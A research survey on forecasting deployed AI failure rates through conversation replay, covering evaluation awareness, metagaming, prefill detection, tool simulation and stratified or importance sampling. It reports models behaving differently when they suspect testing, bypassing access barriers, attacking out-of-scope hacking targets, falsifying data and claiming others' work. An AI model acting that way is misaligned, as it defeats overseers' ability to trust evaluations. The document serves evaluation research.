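The judge, GPT-5.4, may also favor other OpenAI models because they follow similar policies, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The match with Anthropic's results is better evidence that any bias did not greatly change the order, at least for the 11 models in both rankings. Using a judge from a third developer would test this more directly.

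### Short, old and public conversations

About 67% of the conversations in OpenAI's WildChat sample had two user turns or fewer. Failures that develop slowly, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on the chatbot, have little chance to appear in conversations this short. A tester could oversample long conversations, but only 3.7% of WildChat's go beyond ten turns. ShareChat's conversations are longer on average, but nobody has checked forecasts from that dataset against real traffic.

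The conversations were also two to three years old when OpenAI replayed them. People now ask chatbots to do things that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't, and the gap between those conversations and current use will grow as models improve. Newer independent data are scarce. The AI Observatory measures how people use AI without relying on companies' reports. Its 24,521 conversations came from seven datasets that earlier researchers had collected, according to MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 replies would probably not appear in a replay of 24,521 conversations.

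OpenAI validated the forecasts only on its own models. Earlier OpenAI models wrote the assistant's turns in WildChat, and their style may be closer to GPT-5.4's than to Claude's or Gemini's. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behavior of other developers' models as well, and ask those developers to run the same check on their own traffic.

Developers can also train their models on public logs. Zhao and colleagues promoted WildChat partly as training data and used it to train a version of Llama 2. A model that had learned good answers to these prompts would look safer in the replay than in real use, while one that had learned to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers might look worse. Comparing the model's results on conversations from before and after its training cutoff could reveal the problem, but even ShareChat ends in October 2025, which may be too early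 for the newest models.

Sheahan and Carroll want developers to validate newer public collections against private traffic, with users' consent. Any public collection could also end up in training data. An independent institute could avoid this by keeping the conversations private and running the tests itself, but other researchers couldn't then check its work.

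## Whether the model can tell that the history is artificial

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or it may take risks because nothing seems to be at stake. The starting conversation can raise suspicion in two ways. The situation may look like a test, for example because the user sets an exam question or someone has left a password in plain view. The assistant's earlier turns may also not sound like anything the model would write.

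Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, and prefill awareness is its ability to recognize that assistant turns were inserted or edited. A conversation can contain cues for one without the other. A replayed conversation about a tax return doesn't look like a test, but an older model wrote the assistant's turns. In one of Petri's invented scenarios, the target writes all of its own turns, but the scenario may look staged.

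### Recognizing a test

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and conventional tests. Some of these tests were alignment tests, which tempt the model to scheme or cheat. The others tested mathematics, coding and question answering.

The researchers gave each finished transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. This shows whether the model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether it was considering the question as it worked. They also had a monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before replying. The monitor looked for explicit statements that the conversation was an evaluation, known as verbalized awareness. It also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model's work.

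| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Spoken awareness | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The copy that labeled the transcripts seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mislabeled, users were testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

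GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned that it might be in a test in at most about a quarter of its runs on alignment tests. In the other runs, it may not have considered the possibility, or it may have considered it without writing it down. The rate of mentions is therefore best read as a minimum for how often the model considers that it might be in a test.

Rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in the real conversations on all three measures. But GPT-5.2 had written the assistant's turns in those conversations, so the experiment can't show whether a model would recognize a replay from another model's turns. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, where GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned an evaluation in about 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. Turns from a close predecessor don't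 seem to have made it more suspicious, at least not in its written reasoning.

### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI published a study of metagaming in March 2026. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player uses knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Metagaming can distort a result even if the model hasn't decided whether it is being tested. In one example, an unfinished version of o3 had instructions not to use code for its working. It reasoned that someone might inspect the record and see the code, so it should comply. The behavior was good, but a model that obeys for this reason might disobey when it thinks nobody is checking.

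Such reasoning became more common while OpenAI was training o3 to solve hard problems, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model recognized the test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests. In one of the tests, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

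A fall in metagaming isn't necessarily reassuring. In a test that pushed the model to falsify a log, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of runs late in that training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehavior dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

### The bias can run either way

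In December 2026, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. For this kind of behavior, the tests made the models look worse than they were in production, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models behave better when they suspect a test.

One test of this kind, OpenAI's Respecting Warnings, starts just after the model has run into a barrier in a professional task, such as an access-denied error. The model should not try to get around the barrier. OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra card that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A model that sees the barrier as part of a puzzle may think it is supposed to get past it. Consistent with this, OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what a test is measuring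 help explain the gap.

Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But it would have overestimated failure rates for the models that reason most about grading.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

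If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. But mistaking real use for a test can itself be dangerous. The institute points out that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then acted outside their instructions.

### Newer models and spoken suspicion

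Newer models more often state a suspicion that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such statements in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days with it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

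Using real tasks no longer avoids the problem entirely. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, the reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay. But metagaming was almost equally common in production and in the replay, possibly because Astra noticed flaws in the simulation without thinking about how anyone would grade it.

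OpenAI also checked whether this suspicion could explain Astra's better record on serious misbehavior. It excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, but this check can't rule out an effect from suspicion that the models didn't express.

### Recognizing inserted words

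Wang and colleagues studied prefill awareness with harmless questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They avoided controversial subjects because a model might reject an objectionable turn for its content without detecting that someone else had written it. They asked each of 1,527 questions in seven wordings and kept only those that the model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

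The researchers then inserted one of three kinds of text: unfinished reasoning, about the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by a request for a final answer. In the main experiment, the text argued for the option the model normally rejected.

The researchers measured detection and resistance separately. A model counted as detecting the insertion if it answered "not me" when they later asked whether all its earlier text was its own. It counted as resisting if its final answer differed from the inserted position, whether or not it mentioned anything odd. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5.

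| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening words of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text that it had really written, so it wasn't simply answering "not me" to everything.

Replaying a conversation means inserting complete earlier replies. Opus 4.5 rarely detected this kind of insertion, but it often abandoned the inserted position even when it did not detect the insertion. A tester who checked only for detection would therefore overestimate how often the model accepted the history.

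Detection depended mainly on the inserted text's style, and resistance mainly on its content. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose nearly fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against the model's preference rather than for it, the odds of resistance were about 32 times as high, while the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high.

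The table probably understates how well Opus 4.5 would recognize a typical prefix. Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text itself, on instruction, whereas real prefixes often come from another model. It also had to answer the detection question immediately. With the most effective wording, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning, but that figure is partly an artifact of the visible tags around the reasoning, which Opus 4.5 seldom uses for casual questions. When it explained how it had detected inserted reasoning, it cited such structural oddities 97% of the time.

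Models rarely mention tampering unless asked about it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. When the researchers asked for a suspicion rating from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a randomly chosen replacement above a randomly chosen original turn about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than chance.

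### Effects that the model doesn't report

Someone else's words can affect a model's next reply even if the model never identifies them as foreign. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this effect with entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If *p* is the probability of each token, the entropy is

**H = −Σ p ln p**

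It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as more tokens become plausible.

Five chat models each read their own and the other four models' replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own text. Among models with about 70 billion parameters, the gap between a model's own text and other models' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. A gap of 0.4 is equivalent to choosing among about 50% more equally likely tokens (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters, and Llama's base model, which had no chat training, didn't show the effect.

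A model is likely to be less predictable when it continues another model's conversation than when it continues its own. The study did not test whether this makes failures more or less common. Older prefixes added a fairly modest error to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts, but those prefixes came from a closely related model.

G. and Lindsey also found that models use a separate internal mechanism to answer when asked whether they wrote a text. This mechanism becomes active only just before the answer, which may explain why the models in the other study could often detect a replaced turn when asked but almost never mentioned one unprompted.

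### Disowning misconduct

Misalignment-continuation tests check whether a model continues misconduct already in its transcript. They work as intended only if the model accepts the transcript as its own. After each continuation, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the histories. If it knew that the misconduct wasn't its own, its refusal to continue may reveal little about what it would do after misconduct it had actually committed.

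The experiment had no control, so the 88% isn't a reliable measure of detection. A control would have used transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really had misbehaved in these ways, to see how often it disowned those too. Such transcripts are hard to obtain because the model rarely misbehaves like this.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of a model's own histories that it claims and the share of other histories that it disowns. For Opus 4.5, the result depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how often it would disown its own misconduct. If it would also disown 88% of that, its balanced accuracy would be (12% + 88%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. If it would disown none, its balanced accuracy would be (100% + 88%) / 2 = 94%.

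The quality of the work can also influence what a model claims as its own. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful transcripts than failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made, and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

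But objectionable content doesn't always lead a model to disown a text. Wang and colleagues also inserted answers to questions about ethics and power-seeking, most of which Opus 4.5 would normally answer differently. The model resisted these insertions much more often than the harmless ones. Its continuations treated them as a loaded question or its own mistake, and essentially never as someone else's words. The 88% may therefore include some real recognition, although nobody can tell how much.

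### Tags that only the model could see

Some detections had a simpler cause. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, had saved an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages. When the researchers reloaded these transcripts and sent them to some other models, Inspect added the identifier to the end of the assistant's turns, as a tag containing a long string of meaningless characters. The target model received the tags as part of the text, but Inspect's transcript viewer didn't show them to a person checking the conversation.

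Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence. In one case it explained that it would not put hidden tracking data in its messages to users. On chat transcripts, its "attribution rate", presumably the share of transcripts it recognized as foreign, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding tasks, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without them, but with 47 transcripts in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

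### Simulating tools

A replay can also look artificial after the prefix ends. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test, and each one needs a plausible result. The recorded results fit only if the new model makes the same calls as the old one. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results, with four aids:

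- the original transcript, so that an identical call gets the same result and a similar one gets a plausible variation
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands and return the real output
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

The original transcript also helps the simulator reproduce problems such as a temporary outage, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. The transcript becomes less useful once the new model acts very differently from the original one.

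The test of the simulator used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 produced the new runs, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real continuation from each pair. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

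The judge could recognize a poor simulation, since it was right 88.4% of the time without the aids. But the researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against versions of this judge, so a different judge might have found flaws that this one missed. They also used only tasks for which they had the full state of the code, and tasks that depend on outside systems may be harder to simulate.

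For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, which picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this figure more informative about evaluation awareness than the rates of spoken suspicion, because the original traffic came from a mix of models. But the judge reads finished runs, while the target can investigate its surroundings, for instance by running the same command twice and comparing the results. The target could therefore notice an inconsistency that isn't in the runs the judge reads. In December 2026, OpenAI warned that inconsistent tool results can still reveal a simulation, and that newer models are better at spotting them.

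### Practical checks

A tester can measure both the errors and the suspicion that a replay environment causes by running an on-policy control, in which a model continues its own conversations. To measure suspicion, the tester compares the rates of spoken awareness and metagaming in the replay with those in the original traffic.

Inserted misconduct needs a different control because genuine examples are scarce. The tester could instruct the target to write some misaligned transcripts, remove the instruction, and mix these transcripts with ones written by another model. If the target disowned both kinds equally often, it would probably be reacting to the content rather than to who wrote it. This control is imperfect because a model may write differently when told to misbehave.

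Matching the target's style can make insertions much harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its ordinary replies to imitate while writing the inserted text, detection fell from 34% to 6% for unfinished reasoning, from 35% to zero for opening words, and from 9% to zero for complete replies. Having another model paraphrase the text is likely to make it easier to detect, because the new wording is a cue. The tester should also read the raw request that the target receives, since a transcript viewer may hide tags and differences in how tool calls appear.

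Testers should ask the model whether the history is artificial only after it has given the reply they want to measure, because asking earlier could change that reply. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 about insertions, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. The wording of the question also affects how well the model detects insertions. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on coding transcripts was 80% with one version of the question and 54% with a version that didn't mention insertion. A report should therefore give the exact wording and the rate of false alarms on the model's own text.

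Reporting detection alongside the failure rate can change how readers interpret the failure rate. In an invented example, a model continues the misconduct in 50 of 1,000 inserted histories (5%). It disowns 800 of the histories and continues the misconduct in 16 of those (2%). It accepts the other 200 as its own and continues the misconduct in 34 of them (17%). The 5% would then mostly describe histories that the model disowned. The 17% may be closer to what the tester wants to know, but it could be too high if the model was more likely both to accept histories with milder misconduct and to continue them.

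## Choosing hard starting points on purpose, and correcting for it

Even a replay that no model could recognize as artificial will miss failures that are too rare for its sample. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* random ones is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. One that occurs in 1 of every 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million, but it would still matter in use. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), so a failure in 1 of every 10 million replies would happen about 250 times a day.

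Hard starting states produce more failures, and the tester can still estimate the real failure rate if they know how much more often they sampled each kind of state than it occurs in normal use.

### What a sample can rule out

A failure also has to appear often enough for someone to notice it. Williams and colleagues set their limit for new misbehavior in GPT-5.4 at about 3 in 100,000, which they calculated as the lowest rate at which a behavior would almost always appear at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations.

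The exact figure was 0.00286%. A behavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of its appearing fewer than 10 times is 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to 10 new kinds of misbehavior, so the chance of missing at least one is no more than 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the audit catches every behavior that appears 10 times. If the audit needed 30 examples to catch a behavior, the threshold would rise to about 0.0066%. The threshold also applies to each kind separately, so ten new kinds just below it could together affect nearly 0.03% of conversations.

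### Conversations that earlier models got wrong

An easy way to collect hard starting states is to keep the ones on which earlier models failed. OpenAI chose the real prompts in its Challenging Prompts set this way. It introduced the set because models were doing too well on its older tests for the scores to show further progress.

Challenging Prompts predicted changes in disallowed content barely better than chance, but this finding is based on only 13 cases, in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in 7 of them and replay in 12. The table shows six of the 27 cases that Williams and colleagues examined, including some with smaller changes.

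| Content and models compared | Real rate per 100,000 | Replay forecast per 100,000 | Unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| Sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 9.4 → 7.2 | 12.6 → 9.9 | 8.7% → 0.9% |
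| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 13.2 → 11.4 | 19.7 → 12.0 | 7.7% → 0% |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0% → 21.0% |

The hard set fails most clearly on extremism. The real rate rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but neither model gave any unsafe replies to the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't show the change. The size of the rise is uncertain because a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 must be based on very few flagged replies.

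The hard set can also exaggerate an improvement. On its prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's replies were unsafe and none of GPT-5.4's were, but the real rate fell by only about a seventh.

Across all 27 cases, Challenging Prompts got 16 right and replay got 20. Replay alone was right in six cases and Challenging Prompts alone in two, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among the 13 larger changes, replay alone was right in five and Challenging Prompts alone in none, but three of those five were extremism cases, where the hard set gave no information. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts got 7 of the 10 larger changes right and replay got 9.

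Predicting a rate from a hard set requires an extra step, because nobody expects 21% of ordinary replies to be harassment. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the equation

**log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the hard set) + β**

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's perfect score became a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4 and the replay forecast was 12.0.

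Replay was closer in six of nine categories. Its overall advantage (*p* = 0.047) remains unconfirmed because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

### Why old failures flatter a new model

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It affects any test set chosen for past failures, because some of those failures were bad luck.

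Suppose a model fails half the time on each of 1,000 risky prompts and 1% of the time on each of another 99,000 (the figures are invented). Running each prompt once would produce about 500 failures from the risky prompts and 990 from the others. If a tester kept those 1,490 prompts and ran the same model on them again, it would fail on about 260, so the failure rate on the selected prompts would fall from 100% to 17% with no change to the model.

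The remedy is to ignore the replies used for selection and rerun the old model alongside the new one. OpenAI seems to do this, since its GPT-5.4 card reports scores from the latest versions of earlier models.

Even with a second run, the comparison is unfair to the old model. Suppose the new model also has 1,000 risky prompts and the same overall failure rate of 1.5%, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the old model's. It would fail on about 1.5% of the selected prompts, while the old model would fail on 17%. The new model would look more than 11 times as safe because the tester chose the prompts for the old model's weaknesses alone.

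Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four datasets of reading and common-sense questions. They used one model at a time to filter out easy questions, then tested every model on what remained. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered the questions.

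Models dropped several places in the ranking when the same pretrained model had filtered the questions, except for the weakest models, which had little room to fall. No model rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, so excluding the model that selected the questions isn't enough to make the ranking reliable.

People who write questions to fool a model can cause the same problem. On two sets of questions written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below that. The studies used older models and didn't test safety, but the cause of the bias isn't specific to older models or to tests of other abilities.

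Phang and colleagues also found that filtering tended to select questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on. A hard safety set probably has a similar problem. If a judge chose the conversations by flagging earlier replies, the set will include borderline cases and some of the judge's mistakes. Someone should check the conversations by hand, because a few disputed cases could determine which model looks safer.

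Phang and colleagues suggest selecting examples with a varied group of models, which may reduce the penalty for any one of them. But this approach would cost more and still favor disputed questions.

### Weighting the groups back to their true shares

A tester can't correct for how conversations were selected for Challenging Prompts by weighting the results. Conversations that earlier models handled well had no chance of entering the set, so no weighting of the included conversations can make them represent the excluded ones.

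Stratified sampling avoids this by taking some conversations from every group. The tester divides the traffic into groups, for example with a safety classifier, and chooses how many conversations to test from each. If group *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of traffic and the model fails in a share *f*ₖ of its tests, the estimated overall rate is the same weighted sum as in the earlier comparison of models A and B:

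**F(D) ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …**

The tester can take as many abusive conversations as they like without biasing this estimate, because the weights restore the true mix. But the choice affects the estimate's standard error, its typical distance from the true rate:

**standard error = √( Σ wₖ² fₖ(1 − fₖ) / nₖ )**

where *n*ₖ is the number of tests in group *k*, and *f*ₖ is now the group's true failure rate.

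Model A fails in 0.02% of ordinary conversations, 0.5% of tense ones and 5% of abusive ones, so its true overall rate is 38.6 failures per 100,000 conversations. With 3,000 tests, the results would be as follows.

| How the tester divides 3,000 tests | Ordinary | Tense | Abusive | Expected failures | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 2,940 | about 54 | about 6 | 1.2 | 36 |
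| Equal thirds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55 | 44 |
| Best allocation | 2,671 | 245 | 84 | 6 | 28 |

Splitting the sample into equal thirds would produce nearly 50 times as many failures as a simple random sample but a less accurate estimate. Half of model A's real failures come from ordinary conversations, yet a sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations has an 82% chance of containing no failures. If it contained none, the overall estimate would be about 19 per 100,000. A single ordinary failure would add 98, raising the estimate to about 117. The 50 failures from abusive conversations would make the estimate for that group very precise, but the group contributes only 10 per 100,000 to the total.

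The best allocation gives 89% of the tests to ordinary conversations, 8% to tense ones and 3% to abusive ones. It comes from a rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934:

**nₖ is proportional to wₖ √( fₖ(1 − fₖ) )**

The square root in the rule limits how much oversampling is useful. Model A is 250 times as likely to fail in an abusive conversation as in an ordinary one, but the rule samples abusive conversations at only about 15 times the rate of ordinary ones. Splitting the sample into equal thirds samples them at 490 times the rate.

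Even the best allocation leaves a standard error almost three-quarters as large as the rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 163,000 tests, compared with 259,000 for a simple random sample.

The gain depends mainly on how well the groups separate failures from successes. Suppose a better classifier found 1% of traffic that contained 90% of model A's failures. The best allocation of 3,000 tests would then give a standard error of about 15 per 100,000. Random sampling would need about 18,000 tests to match that.

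Gains in practice can be smaller. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped questions by how uncertain a second model was about the answers. Dividing tests equally or in proportion to group size reduced the average squared error to about 91% of that of random sampling. An approximation to Neyman's rule reduced it to about 84%, which makes the typical error roughly 8% smaller than with random sampling.

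### Choosing an allocation before knowing the failure rates

Neyman's rule uses the failure rates that the tester is trying to measure. A common solution is to start with a small pilot sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which is about checking AI outputs by hand, takes ten items from each group and estimates each group's accuracy as

**(number correct + ½) / (number checked + 1)**

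Without the added half, a group with no errors would appear to have no variation and would get none of the remaining tests.

Ten items per group are too few when failures are rare. For model A, the pilot would have a 57% chance of finding no failures in any group. All three groups would then have the same estimated failure rate of 4.5%, and the rule would divide the remaining tests almost in proportion to group size. The standard error would be about 36 per 100,000, no better than for a simple random sample.

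The previous model's failure rates in each group would often be a better guide, if the new model is similar enough. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which sets allocations from automatic scores, also concludes that the same rule can help or harm.

The judge's mistakes also matter, because a false alarm in a large group gets a large weight in the estimate. Under the best allocation for model A, if the judge wrongly flagged one reply from the ordinary group, the estimate would rise by about 37 per 100,000 and nearly double. A person should therefore check every flagged reply from that group.

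### Giving each conversation its own weight

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual conversations. The tester draws *n* starting states from a distribution *Q* that favors risky ones, and weights each result by how much rarer or more common the state is in real traffic:

**F(D) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [D(h) / Q(h)] × failure(h)**

*D*(*h*) is the probability of starting state *h* in real traffic, *Q*(*h*) is its probability in the test, and failure(*h*) is 1 if the reply was a failure and 0 otherwise. If the test draws a starting state 20 times as often as it occurs in real traffic, a failure there counts as one-twentieth of a failure.

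Nobody knows the probability that a user will write a particular conversation, but a developer with a log of *N* stored conversations can treat the log as all of its traffic, so that *D*(*h*) is 1/*N*, and set *Q* from classifier scores. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this kind of correction when testing code models. It scores each selection method separately on how many failures it finds and how accurately it estimates the failure rate, since a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

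The estimate is unbiased only if every conversation that could produce a failure has some chance of selection. Very small chances are also a problem, because one failure in a conversation drawn at a hundredth of the normal rate counts as 100 failures. A simple safeguard is to draw half the sample at random and half from the risky conversations. Every conversation then has at least half its normal chance of selection, so no failure counts as more than two.

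Selecting the starting conversations can greatly increase the chance of seeing a very rare failure. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a classifier can pick out 1% of traffic that contains 90% of the cases. A million tests within that 1% would almost certainly find the failure at least once, while a million random tests would have about a 10% chance. But to get a million starting points from that 1%, the developer would need a log of 100 million conversations. And if the classifier were no better than chance at spotting this failure, the selected tests would be no more likely to find it than random ones.

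Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of deployment simulation could use stratified sampling to estimate such risks, though they haven't tested this. They also warn that it would not be enough if a failure depends on a new ability that old conversations never require.

### Rare failures that depend on the starting state

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, one starting conversation in 10 million might trigger it every time, or every starting conversation might carry a one-in-10-million risk. In the first case, the tester has to search through many starting conversations, while in the second they could generate many replies to any one of them. Recent methods for estimating rare failures mostly vary either the starting conversation or the reply, so they measure different risks.

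Wu and Hilton (2024) varied the starting state in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used tiny models with one to four layers, which always chose their most likely next token. They built the inputs from random strings of tokens from sources such as Python code and Spanish text, so they knew the exact probability of every input. They counted a particular next token as the failure, with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

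Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, followed by extrapolation from the model's internal activations. Both did better than plain sampling, which would nearly always have found no failures. Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,536 recorded activations can stand in for about 4 billion.

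*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. A tester who worries most about false reassurance might therefore prefer recombination, even where another method has a smaller average error.

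Real prompts are harder to work with because their probabilities are unknown. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) deals with this by using templates for mathematics problems. Each template defines every possible input. The method learns which inputs tend to cause mistakes, samples more of them and reweights the results.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built an artificial distribution of prompts from another model's vocabulary. They looked for prompts that made a model write far too much or repeat itself. Their method finds, for example, the worst 10% of prompts, generates variations on them, and finds the worst 10% again. Five steps would reach behavior with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, without 100,000 tests.

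The method needs only a model's replies, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 tests. But users' prompts don't come from this distribution. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behavior occurs in use.

### Extrapolating to more queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used ordinary sentences and forecast what would happen with far more of them. For each query they measured an elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful reply. They converted it to a score,

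**ψ = −log(−log p)**

The highest risk score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest score in a larger one.

They tested this on requests, written by another model, for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

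Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for key information. The average error was about a factor of 1.5.

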